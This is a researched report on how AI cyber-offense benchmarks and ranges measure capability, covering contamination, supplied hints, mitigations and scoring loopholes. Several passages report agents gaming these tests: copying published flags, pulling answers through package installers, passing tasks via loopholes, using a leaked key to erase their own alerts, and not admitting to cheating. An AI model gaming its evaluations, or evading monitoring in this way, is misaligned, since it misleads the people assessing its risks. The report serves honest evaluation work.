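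Some of the searching was harmless. Lee and colleagues describe one task in which the agent read a general educational site about contest techniques, examined the target program and found the flaw itself. The agent without search also solved the task, so internet access made no difference to the score here.

### What counts as the answer key

The simplest remedy is to disable search, but real attackers can use the whole web. Lee and colleagues say that disabling search would prevent a proper evaluation of an agent's full potential.

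Whether a web page counts as help or as the answer depends on what the puzzle represents. If it represents an undiscovered flaw in a company's private software, no walkthrough would exist outside the test, so finding one is no evidence that the agent could break in. But if it represents a published flaw in widely used software, real attackers can read about it, and finding a good explanation is part of their work. CAISI's account of solution contamination allows for this difference because it refers to information that would not be available in the setting the test imitates.

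Copying a flag is easier to judge. A real target, such as a bank, doesn't have its secrets posted on a hobbyist's website, so an agent that submits a copied flag has shown only that it can search. Most of the cases Lee and colleagues counted involved copied flags. The harder cases fall in between, such as when an agent reads a write-up of a similar puzzle from another year. A human contestant could have read the same write-up, but it may give away most of the method.

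### Keeping the answers out

CAISI now limits internet access in its cyber tests with an allowlist, a list of the sites that a sandbox may contact. The testers first reviewed how their agents had been using the internet. The agents had mostly installed software, though some also consulted documentation or used an online database of factorised numbers for cryptography tasks. CAISI now lets agents install software packages and visit selected sites during cyber tests, but runs coding tests entirely offline.

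An allowlist is easy to set up and reduces the danger to outsiders. But the agent can read only the sources that testers thought to include, so it can't search freely when a task involves unfamiliar software. An allowlist can also let answers through. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, the agent used an ordinary package installer to download the benchmark's own software, which contained all the flags. CAISI saw something similar on a coding benchmark, where o3 installed a newer version of a program and read how its developers had fixed the bug. Testers who allow package installation therefore need to check that the available packages don't contain the answers.

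If a task is fresh, a model can't look up the solution, because nobody has published one. Fresh tasks also help when a model may have read write-ups during training, which disconnecting it from the internet can't prevent. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit this second problem by choosing recent contests. Nearly half their tasks came out after December 2023, when the training data of all but one of their models ended. That protection doesn't extend to models trained later.

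Lee and colleagues tried to measure the effect of memory by telling D-CIPHER not to use pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the task. The average for two models fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, which they attribute largely to the loss of remembered solutions. That may be right, but a model that takes the instruction literally might also hold back general knowledge it needs, so the experiment doesn't separate memory from skill very well.

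They mainly propose testing agents in live contests, of which there are hundreds a year. Their system, CTFusion, lets many agents compete through a single team account. Each agent sees only its own progress, so one agent's success doesn't spoil a puzzle for the rest. CTFusion sends the organisers only the first correct flag for each puzzle, which stops the agents from cluttering the scoreboard.

In July and August 2025, Lee and colleagues entered three models, each with two kinds of agent, in five contests. One was a later edition of a contest that had supplied tasks to Cybench. The agents solved 6.3% of the live tasks on average, compared with 14.4% of the tasks in NYU CTF Bench. The live contests may have been harder. CTFtime's weights, which roughly indicate an event's difficulty, averaged 39.64 for them and 31.64 for the older contests. Lee and colleagues say they can't separate the effect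 of difficulty from that of memory. The three models finished in the same order on both sets of tasks, so the older benchmark may still have ranked them adequately, even if its scores were too high.

The live contests used the ordinary agents, without the added search tool. The claim that live contests prevent agents from looking up answers therefore rests on the reasonable assumption that there are no answers to find, since these contests didn't measure how a searching agent would score. Testing one would be well worth doing, because only in a live contest can an agent have the same internet as its human rivals. Live contests also allow a direct comparison with those rivals. In one contest, the best combination of model and agent ranked 335th, when 642 teams had solved at least one puzzle.

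A live contest happens only once, so a tester can't give next year's model the same puzzles under the same conditions. That makes it hard to tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or easier puzzles. Private tasks avoid this problem as long as they stay private, but outsiders can't check their quality. Neither approach changes the kind of task, and a new contest puzzle still has a guaranteed solution and no defender.

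The remaining option is to allow internet searches and check the transcript for cheating afterwards. CAISI found that its AI reviewers were more reliable when they could compare the agent's actions with the intended solution. It also had several reviewers check each log, and it recommends stating the rules clearly in the instructions so that they can be enforced. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes. Asking models whether they cheated is no substitute for this review. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked.

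Review lets the agent use the web as an attacker would, but it catches only what the reviewers notice, which is why CAISI presents its 0.3% as a lower bound. It also can't show whether an agent that copied a flag could have solved the task without help. Scoring the run as a failure may underestimate the agent, and discarding it removes a task from the average. Rerunning the task without the internet would help, but the agent would also lose access to online manuals.

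Testers could adapt Mahoney and Chan's method of trying a detector that should fail. In a hacking test, an agent with a search engine but no connection to the target should capture almost no flags. If it captured many, the testers would know, before reading any transcripts, that the answers were easy to get without attacking the target.

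## CyberGym, CVE-Bench and OpenAI's hints: the effect of supplied files

An attacker breaking into a company must find its machines, work out what software they run, get the code if it is public, and choose which part to examine. An agent in a sandbox without internet access can't search outside it, so testers usually supply the results of this work: the target's address, a copy of its source code and sometimes a note about the flaw. Using a known flaw also makes scoring easier, because a program can check whether the agent has triggered it.

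The score can't measure any step that a supplied file replaces. A few testers have varied how much help they give, which gives some idea of how much those steps matter.

### Four levels of help

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects, most of them written in C or C++. The flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs in open-source programs by feeding them huge numbers of random inputs. The agent must write an input that crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired one. The test copies contain sanitizers, which stop a program and print an error report when it mishandles memory, so success is easy to recognise.

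The codebases are large, with a median of about 387,000 lines. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which human experts took about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. They tested GPT-4.1 with four amounts of help:

| Level | What the agent gets | GPT-4.1's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The unrepaired code | 3.5% |
| 1 | The code and a short description of the flaw | 9.4% |
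| 2 | All of that, plus a crash trace showing which lines the program was running when it failed | 13.1% |
| 3 | All of that, plus the patch (the developers' fix) and the repaired code | 17.1% |

The description alone raised the number of solved tasks from about 53 to 141, although the median description is only 24 words long. In one successful run, the description named the faulty function and the condition that triggered the fault. The agent searched the code for those names, found a sample file in the right format and made a malformed version of it. Its second attempt crashed the program. Without the description, the agent would have had to decide where to look in about two million lines of code.

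However, the step from level 0 to level 1 mixes two effects. At level 0 the agent may look for any flaw, but the success rate counts only inputs that stop working once the developers have fixed one particular flaw, so an agent that finds a different flaw fails the task. The 3.5% is therefore GPT-4.1's rate of finding that particular flaw, which is lower than its rate of finding any flaw. Wang and colleagues also ran the level 0 setting on the latest versions of 431 projects, where any new flaw counted, and checked the crashes by hand. GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common.

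Even at the level with the most supplied information, where GPT-4.1 had the description, the location of the crash and the fix, it failed on about 83% of the tasks, so not knowing where to look can't have been its only problem. It also struggled to construct the input. At level 1, it solved 43.5% of the tasks whose known crashing input was shorter than 10 bytes, but fewer than 7% of those where it was longer than 100 bytes.

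Level 3 corresponds to a real situation, because attackers study new patches to attack people who haven't installed them yet. Level 1, the standard setting, is harder to match to a real situation. Wang and colleagues had a language model write the descriptions from developers' notes on their fixes, and they dropped flaws whose notes were uninformative. Anyone who could read such a note in an open-source project could normally read the fix too. The level 1 agent therefore has more information than an attacker looking for an undiscovered flaw, but less than one working from a published fix.

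Cutting the sandbox off from the internet can also handicap the agent. In the successful run described above, the agent lacked a program for viewing binary files and installed one. Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, a ready-made version of the benchmark, runs the agent without internet access, so it can't install new tools.

### When the help hides differences

Level 1 scores have risen sharply since 2025, when the best result that Wang and colleagues reported was 22.0%, from GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. Anthropic's Mythos scored 83.1% in April 2026, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* by the security company depthfirst, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%. depthfirst considers level 1 saturated. Some of the remaining failures come from inconsistencies between the description, the patch and the scoring, so a difference between 90% and 95% may mean little.

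It is now more useful to compare agents that get the crashing input with agents that get only the code. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) did this with 920 flaws. In the easier setting, the agent received a crashing input and the crash log, and only had to repair the program. In the harder one, it had to find a flaw, write a crashing input and then repair the program. Each run ended after 90 minutes or $10 of model use, except that one set of runs had no cost limit.

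| Model | Repair only, with crashing input and log | Everything from the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% |

With the files supplied and the same budget, the three models were within about 4 percentage points of each other. Without the files, GPT-5.4 led Opus 4.6 by 28 points. A tester who ran only the easier setting, with the files, would have missed this gap.

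The harder setting also involves more work, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the files. But Shi and colleagues recorded how far each run got. GPT-5.4 produced a crashing input in 67.9% of its runs and completed a working repair in 65.9%, so nearly all its failures came before the repair. The same was true of Opus 4.6, at 39.7% and 37.9%.

Much of Opus 4.6's difficulty came from the cost limit. Removing it raised the model's score from 37.9% to 62.6% in the harder setting, but by less than 2 points in the easier one, where the crashing input was supplied. That input had saved the model an expensive search that it could often have completed by itself. Testers who measure the effect of a helper file on a tight budget may therefore conclude that a model is incapable of a task when it only needed more money, and an attacker with a larger budget wouldn't face the same limit.

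The definition of success matters even more here than in the original CyberGym. Shi and colleagues accepted any flaw that the agent found and repaired. If they had required the repair to fix the original flaw as well, GPT-5.4's score would have been 22.2% instead of 65.9%. The higher figure is usually more relevant for assessing the threat from attackers, since they don't need to exploit a particular flaw.

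### A description of the flaw, or none

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on working copies of open-source web applications with 40 flaws that the US government's public database rates as critical. Both of its settings supply the application's address and a list of eight outcomes that count as a successful attack, such as reading a protected file or logging in as the administrator. Only the one-day setting also supplies the database's description of the flaw.

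Even the zero-day setting leaves out the search for a target. Zhu and colleagues noticed that one agent kept checking the target machine for other ways in, although the instructions gave the application's location. They reasonably list this as a misunderstanding of the task, but a real attacker would have to do the same checking.

The reported figures for the first experiments, which used GPT-4o, are too inconsistent to show how much the description helped. Zhu and colleagues give a best result of 13% with the description in one place, but 13% without it and 25% with it in another. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper about hacking agents, lists the original results as 10% without and 12.5% with. In a talk on *CVE-Bench* published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a member of the benchmark's team put the rate without a description at about 10%. On 40 tasks, the difference between 10% and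 12.5% is one task, and the difference between 13% and 25% is about five.

A less expected result was that the agent AutoGPT did better without the description when it had five attempts. Zhu and colleagues found in its logs that, without the description, it sometimes came across an easier flaw than the one described. A hint can therefore lower a score if it directs the agent to a harder flaw than the agent would have found by itself.

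The tools in the sandbox also help agents. The more successful of the specialised agents had a standard program that automates one common kind of web attack. The agent taken from Cybench solved 2.5% of the tasks in five attempts, even when given the description. Both ran on the same model, so some of the difference was presumably due to the tool and how well they used it.

### Withholding the source code

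By February 2026 the scores were much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports 90% on CVE-Bench for GPT-5.3-Codex and 87% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. These are single-attempt success rates averaged over three runs. OpenAI used the zero-day prompt and gave the agent no source code, so it had to learn about each application by probing it remotely.

An agent with a copy of the code can read it for mistakes and test an attack on that copy before using it on the target. Without the code, the agent has to work out how the application behaves from its responses. Withholding the code therefore restores some of the work that sealed tests usually leave out, so a 90% score is stronger evidence of ability than it would be if the agent could read the code.

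But a real attacker who recognised one of these open-source applications could download its code, so in this respect OpenAI's test was harder than the attack it represents. To measure how much the code helps, a tester would have to run the same model with and without it.

CAISI, by contrast, gave its agents a copy of the target's code in its own version of CVE-Bench. Several models removed the protections from their copy, presumably to weaken the live target. CAISI found that this never worked, because the copy wasn't connected to the target.

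There are other reasons to be cautious about the 90% score. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because of technical problems in adapting the benchmark. If GPT-5.3-Codex had failed all six missing tasks, it would have scored about 77%. Its 3-point lead over GPT-5.2-Codex amounts to roughly one task. OpenAI's security experts considered the flaws relatively straightforward.

Even with a zero-day prompt, the model's training data may include information about the flaw. The flaws in CVE-Bench became public in May and June 2024, and Shi and colleagues report that GPT-5.2's training data ends in August 2025.

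The evidence that memory helps the models is weak, though. In CyberGym, GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the flaws disclosed before its training data ended and 5.6% of later ones. In the harder setting of CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.2 scored 21.7% on older flaws and 13.0% on newer ones. Both differences could be due to chance, and most of the other models tested showed almost no difference. GPT-4.1 clearly had some ability that didn't depend on remembering the flaw, because it reproduced 5 of the 142 newer flaws from the code alone, compared with 8 when it also had the description.

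### Files nobody meant to supply

Testers also supply help by accident, as CAISI did with the Cybench answer left in a configuration file. On OpenAI's cyber range, a logging service exposed secrets that GPT-5.3-Codex used in two scenarios. OpenAI then closed the leak and ran both scenarios again. In one, the agent had picked up a leaked password that it was supposed to obtain by finding a flaw in the encryption. After the fix, it found the flaw. In the other, it had used a leaked key to erase the alerts it had set off, and after the fix it failed. The original runs had therefore overstated the model's ability in the second scenario but not in the first, and only repeating the test could show this.

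OpenAI describes both shortcuts as realistic, and real companies leave passwords in logs. Using a leaked password is a legitimate success in a test of whether an agent can reach its goal by any means, but the leak spoils a test of whether the agent can evade a monitoring system.

Loose scoring can have the same effect, as it did when agents passed tasks in CAISI's version of CVE-Bench without using the intended flaw. CAISI checked 15 tasks and found such passes by models including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4. Several models passed the same few tasks this way, which suggests that the problem was mainly with those tasks.

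In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, the benchmark's developers, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describe further loopholes. One task required the agent to make the web application contact a forbidden server. A GPT-4o agent kept passing this complex task by contacting the server itself. In nine other tasks, the scoring program accepted a certain command if it appeared in the database's records, even if the database had never carried it out. Tightening the scoring lowered success rates by up to 10% for the first problem and up to 32.5% for the second.

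OpenAI's figures of 90% and 87% come from version 1.0 of the benchmark, which predates these repairs, so some of those successes may have used a loophole. Loopholes probably do not account for most of them, since the main repairs affected only 12 of the 40 tasks, but a run on the newer version would be better evidence.

### Finding the step that fails

Despite these problems, testers have good reason to help agents on purpose. If an attack has five steps and the agent fails at the second, an unaided test gives a score of zero and doesn't show whether the agent could do the other three. Supplying the result of the second step lets the tester find out. Cybench divides its tasks into questions that serve the same purpose.

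In one scenario on OpenAI's range, the agent has to notice that a server is running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out how it behaves and use what it has learned to take over the server. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them certain memory addresses needed for the last stage. They could evidently do much of the attack but failed to work out those addresses from the program. GPT-5.3-Codex completed the scenario without the hint.

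The aided result was more useful for predicting what models will do next. Without aid, the earlier models failed, and they would have received the same score if they had been nowhere near success. The aided run showed that they lacked only one skill needed for a complete attack, and a later model had that skill.

Removing help can also be informative. Another OpenAI scenario relied on a flaw disclosed in 2025, so OpenAI designed it for agents with web access. GPT-5.3-Codex solved it without browsing, by examining the vulnerable service directly. If the model had failed, OpenAI couldn't have told whether it lacked the skill or only the published information.

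This argument for help works only if testers publish the unaided result next to the aided one and say exactly what they supplied. Even then, an agent that succeeds at each step separately may not succeed at all of them in a row. For instance, the supplied crashing input is known to work, but an agent working alone may spend hours on one that turns out to be useless.

Even an agent that does everything in CyberGym without help has only made a program crash. Turning a crash into control of a computer is a separate skill, which the benchmark ExploitGym tests by giving the agent the crashing input at the start.

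## ExploitGym: real bugs with the defences switched off

An exploit is an input that uses a flaw to give an attacker something, such as the contents of a protected file. Writing one is much harder than causing a crash. In one test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 looked for new flaws through about 830 entry points into open-source programs. It scored above zero, which requires at least a crash, in 78.7% of trials. It reached the top grade, which requires control over which instructions the program runs next, on only 17 targets.

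*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests this harder skill on 898 real flaws that developers had already fixed. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, such as the video software FFmpeg. Another 185 are in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and 193 are in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. For the main experiments, the team switched off several defences that normally protect this software.

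### From a crash to a flag

The agent receives the program's source code and build instructions, the compiled program, a short description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default, it doesn't get the developers' fix.

The target runs separately from the agent's workspace and holds a flag that the agent can read only by running code with privileges it isn't supposed to have. The flag is new for every run, so the agent can't copy it from a website. An allowlist limits the agent's internet access to software packages and the tools for building V8. If the agent captures a flag, an AI judge reads the record of the run and checks whether the agent exploited the assigned flaw. Each model gets one attempt per task, of up to two hours.

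Unlike the Cybench team, Wang and colleagues couldn't supply a working solution for every task. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the highest possible score is unknown. This makes the benchmark more like real attacks than a contest is, because attackers also spend time on bugs they can't exploit. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after classifying a flaw as unusable, and solved only 7 and 12 tasks respectively.

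Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5.1, solved 157 tasks, or 17.5%. GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. None of the other four models solved more than 15. The developers had turned off their safety filters for these runs. OpenAI's normal filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts when the team turned them back on.

The comparison between models isn't perfectly even. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, but *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the prompts as identical. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Mythos Preview trials.

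### What the mitigations do

A running program keeps its code and data at numbered addresses in memory, and many exploits depend on knowing the right address. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) changes the addresses each time the program starts, so an address that was right in one run will probably be wrong in the next. The Linux kernel has its own version, which moves the kernel to a new location in memory each time the computer starts. Testers can switch off both protections in ExploitGym.

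For ordinary programs, they can also switch off stack canaries. A canary is a secret value stored beside the record of where the program should continue when it finishes its current function. An attack that overwrites that record usually overwrites the canary too, so the program checks the canary before using the record and stops if the canary has changed.

V8's heap sandbox isolates the part of memory that holds a web page's objects. If a bug lets an attacker corrupt one of these objects, the sandbox should keep the damage from spreading to the rest of the engine's memory. The remaining switch, in the Linux kernel, controls whether ordinary programs can obtain certain privileges that let them reach more of the kernel's code, and therefore more of its flaws.

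None of these protections repairs a flaw, but they make some flaws useless to attackers.

### Switching them back on

Wang and colleagues then reran each model on the tasks it had solved, with the mitigations on. Each cell below gives the number solved before and after.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All tasks | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 28.7% |
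| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 5.6% |

The other four models had solved 38 tasks between them, and none of those successes survived.

The mitigations also widened the relative gap between the models. Mythos Preview solved 1.3 times as many tasks as GPT-5.5 with the mitigations off and 2.1 times as many with them on. Compared with GPT-5.4, the ratio rose from 2.9 to 15. The difference in the number of tasks solved shrank because all the scores fell. The relative gap likely widened because each mitigation adds a step to the attack, and the relative lead of a model that is somewhat better at every step grows as steps are added.

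Much of Mythos Preview's growing lead over GPT-5.5 came from V8, where 17 of its successes survived, compared with 3 of GPT-5.5's. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 led in both settings, by 22 to 12 and then by 8 to 3. These counts are small, but someone worried about Linux servers might reasonably rank the two models differently from someone worried about browsers. Wang and colleagues consider success on the kernel an especially strong sign of ability, partly because other running programs make the kernel's memory unpredictable and a crash leaves little evidence of what went wrong.

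One of GPT-5.4's V8 tasks shows how much switching off a mitigation can help a model. GPT-5.4 received a five-line script that crashed a debugging version of the engine but produced only a harmless error message in the normal version. It worked out the underlying fault, used it to read memory that should have been out of reach, and eventually ran its own code. The bug became public after the model's training data ended, so GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have remembered it. When the team turned the protections back on, the model could no longer run its own code.

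### Limits of the rerun

The team reran only the solved tasks, so 45 is a minimum. Mythos Preview might have solved some of the other 741 with the mitigations on, since an agent that fails at a task once may succeed on the next attempt.

Chance also affects the rerun results. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks will solve about 50 the first time. If testers rerun those 50 without changing anything, it will solve only about 25. Chance may therefore explain some of the fall from 157 to 45, and a second run with the mitigations still off would have shown how much. Both problems make the mitigations look more effective than they are.

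The models' survival rates also come from different sets of tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both solved only 91 of the same tasks, so one model's set may have contained flaws that were easier to exploit with the mitigations on. A fairer comparison would use those 91 tasks and repeat each one several times.

Even so, the mitigations clearly matter. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain why the four weaker models lost all 38 of their successes.

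The team had a reason to start with the mitigations off, because four of the seven models would probably have scored at or near zero with them on. Switching off a mitigation reveals partial ability that an all-or-nothing score would miss, as does OpenAI's hint about memory addresses. But the resulting score doesn't measure the share of protected programs that a model can break into.

### Flags that didn't count

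ExploitGym's scoring rule produces an error in the opposite direction. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but 69 of them didn't count because it had used a flaw other than the assigned one. GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 90 didn't count for the same reason. Mythos Preview led by 37 tasks under the official rule, but its lead in total flags captured was only 16.

Wang and colleagues read the records of these runs and found that the agent had usually noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. More rarely, it concluded that the assigned flaw was a dead end and searched the program for another. Both involve finding a flaw, which the supplied crashing input was supposed to make unnecessary. The official score therefore leaves out some of the most worrying behaviour in the experiment.

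The rule is useful to a company deciding how urgently to fix a particular bug, but less useful for estimating what an attacker could do, because attackers can use any flaw that works.

Counting every flag, though, would overstate how well a model would do against up-to-date software. The programs are old versions, and a model may remember flaws that their developers have since published and fixed. For Mythos Preview, the figure relevant to an attack on up-to-date software is probably between 157 and 226 with the mitigations off. The team reran only the official successes, so it is unknown how many of the other captures would have worked with the mitigations on.

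The judges that applied the rule were fairly reliable. On 58 runs that human experts had also labelled, the judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, while the one based on Claude Opus 4.6 made two mistakes, both in the agent's favour. Both judges scored most runs, and humans settled disagreements, but only the Claude judge scored the two Claude models that Anthropic tested. Mythos Preview's 157 successes may therefore include a few that the two-judge process would have rejected.

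### More than two hours

The time limit also lowered some scores. Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%. Wang and colleagues then gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 up to six hours per task. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within the first half hour and then made almost no progress. Mythos Preview kept solving tasks well after two hours and hadn't clearly levelled off by six hours.

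A short limit therefore hid little of what Opus 4.6 could do but a good deal of what Mythos Preview could. The seven models together solved 190 different tasks in the two-hour runs, and the six-hour runs raised the total to 239. The models may have solved some of the additional 49 because they had another attempt rather than more time, but a real attacker can have both. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on average, far less than a working exploit for a valuable target might be worth.

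The agents also had no specialised tools for analysing flaws or building exploits, except any they installed themselves. Attackers with better tools might achieve more with the same model.

### An engine without its browser

V8 is part of Chrome, but ExploitGym's agents attack it in a stand-alone program that runs JavaScript without a browser. The team removed this program's built-in functions for reading files and running commands, which would have let an agent fetch the flag without an exploit.

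Chrome runs V8 in a process with very limited access to the rest of the computer. This process sandbox is separate from V8's heap sandbox. Cheng and colleagues compare taking over the engine to taking control of a single browser tab. To reach the user's files, an attacker would normally also have to break out of the process sandbox, probably with a second flaw. Even the 17 V8 successes that survived the mitigations were therefore not complete attacks on Chrome.

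Testing the engine alone makes it easier to rebuild the exact version that contained each flaw and to interpret failures. The engine is also part of a real attack, because a malicious web page can send it JavaScript directly. But a test that ends at the engine can't detect whether an agent could get past the barrier around it.

Anthropic's Firefox evaluation, developed with Mozilla, has the same limitation. The agent attacks a stand-alone copy of the browser's JavaScript engine, without Firefox's process sandbox and some of its other protections. It must read a secret and copy it to another folder. The evaluation uses 50 groups of crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, with five trials for each group.

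The scores rose quickly. In spring 2026, Anthropic described Opus 4.6's success rate at autonomously developing exploits as near 0%. By September, Mythos 5.1 had produced full exploits in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for its predecessor, Mythos 5, and 131 for Claude Opus 5.

Each trial starts from one group of crashes, but the agent can survey all of them and choose which to develop, so it can succeed repeatedly with the same convenient flaw. The figure of 245 therefore doesn't mean that Mythos 5.1 could exploit nearly every flaw in the set. According to *Firefox 147*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results, Mythos Preview used four distinct bugs to run its own code. When Anthropic removed the two easiest, the model produced full exploits in only 4.4% of trials, although it still made at least partial progress in 85.2%. Anthropic's September system card doesn't include this check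 for Mythos 5.1, which had almost reached the maximum score on the full set.

A later experiment is easier to interpret because it counts security patches. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos built 8 working exploits across 18 recent Firefox patches. This comes closer to measuring what defenders want to know, which is how many newly announced flaws an attacker could use before everyone has updated. Anthropic also tried 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code isn't public. The model produced 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the system, so its success didn't depend on having the source code.

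### Scores since the first experiments

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed ExploitGym scores of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% for Mythos 5.1, 28.4% for Mythos 5 and 22.0% for Opus 5.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states whether the mitigations were on for these results. They were probably off, since Cheng and colleagues describe that as the benchmark's standard setting. Earlier results are not a reliable way to estimate how many of these successes would survive the mitigations, because a survival rate measured on one model may be badly wrong for the next. The tested versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were only seven weeks apart, yet 5.6% of one model's successes survived and 17.5% of the other's.

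Other conditions had changed too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a revised version of the benchmark with 869 tasks. The agent stays offline and can't install software during a run, which makes it harder to cheat or escape the sandbox. This has been a more pressing concern since an incident during an ExploitGym run in July. OpenAI limited how much text the model could produce instead of how long it could take. Anthropic set time limits of two and six hours and had each model judge its own exploits.

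One model's score can vary a lot between testers. GPT-5.5 solved 13.4% of the tasks in the original experiments, but a month later OpenAI reported a score of 25.95%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. That difference is about as large as the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. When scores from different testers are compared, the time limit, software version and mitigation setting should therefore be listed with each score.

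ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 V8 flaws, provides stronger evidence about mitigations. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it uses the engine's normal release builds, with the heap sandbox, ASLR and stack canaries enabled. The agent gets the developers' fix but no input that triggers a crash. Mythos Preview achieved full control of the engine on 21 of the 41 flaws, a much higher share than the 17 of 185 V8 tasks it is known to have solved in ExploitGym with mitigations on. The choice of flaws probably explains part of the difference. ExploitBench's flaws came from a public tracker of V8 exploits, while many of ExploitGym's came from automated testing and may not be exploitable at all. Mythos Preview also had six attempts at each flaw in ExploitBench.

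GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that familiarity with old flaws inflated this result. In one run, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it remembered. It scored 39.0% on 20 flaws from June to August 2026, which became public after its training data ended. Some of those flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, and the two scores may not measure quite the same thing. Still, the newer set is the better guide to what Astra can do with an unfamiliar bug.

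OpenAI also had Astra attack a complete browser, with web access and up to 64 helper agents but no ideas from the human experts who supervised it. Astra found several unknown flaws and, after 29 hours, combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that their copy lacked some of the public version's mitigations. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. This was a single browser, and OpenAI hasn't named it, so the times may not be typical. But Astra would have failed a two-hour test with the missing mitigations restored.

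## The Last Ones and Cooling Tower: simulated networks without defenders

After breaking into one machine, an intruder usually still has to find out what else is on the network and reach the machines that hold something valuable. ExploitGym stops before this stage and contest puzzles mostly skip it, but a cyber range can include it. AISI's two best-known ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, test how far agents can get through a small network when nobody tries to stop them.

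### Why AISI built its own networks

AISI started with contest-style tasks, some from public competitions and some it commissioned. By February 2025 it was moving to ranges, partly because the tasks had only Linux targets and simple networks, which Ghanem had criticised. Hardly any of the tasks had good defensive monitoring either, although Ghanem said the ability to avoid detection was probably the first thing to check when evaluating these risks.

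Testers could fix any one of these problems in an existing task. But contest designers had little reason to add much of the missing work, such as examining many machines that turn out to be useless, because human players find it dull. Ghanem thought this work probably included the bottlenecks most worth measuring in an agent. Ready-made ranges didn't suit AISI either, because many were built to train people and often demonstrated a single weakness, with little else for the trainee to try.

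Contest tasks usually run in containers, which share the core of the host computer's operating system. Containers start quickly and cost little, but a container on a Linux host can't run Windows. AISI chose virtual machines, which imitate complete computers, so each can have its own operating system. The virtual machines run on powerful physical servers, and the testers control every connection between the virtual machines. The testers can put a firewall between two parts of the network, install outdated commercial software fairly safely, and run the monitoring tools a real company would use.

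This design made it possible to include defenders, but the ranges AISI reported on in the spring of 2026 had none.

### Starting with a foothold

The agents also started with initial access, and according to Ghanem, the ranges didn't test whether an agent could exploit the company's staff once it was inside. AISI's cyber team had cut back on experiments with human subjects, such as studies of fraudulent emails. The team still considered such emails a serious danger, but thought there was already enough evidence of this to spend its effort elsewhere.

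Suppose an agent could get a foothold in 20% of the companies it tried and then take over 30% of those networks. It would succeed against 6% of the companies, but the range would measure only the 30%. For an attacker who already has a stolen password, 30% is the relevant figure. And 6% may be enough for an attacker who can easily try hundreds of companies.

### Thirty-two steps, then seven

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. An agent gets credit for each step it completes, so evaluators can see how far it got even when the full attack fails.

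Cooling Tower is about operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first complete attack on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across the ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average, so the large difference between the models was in how often they finished.

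GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, also in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

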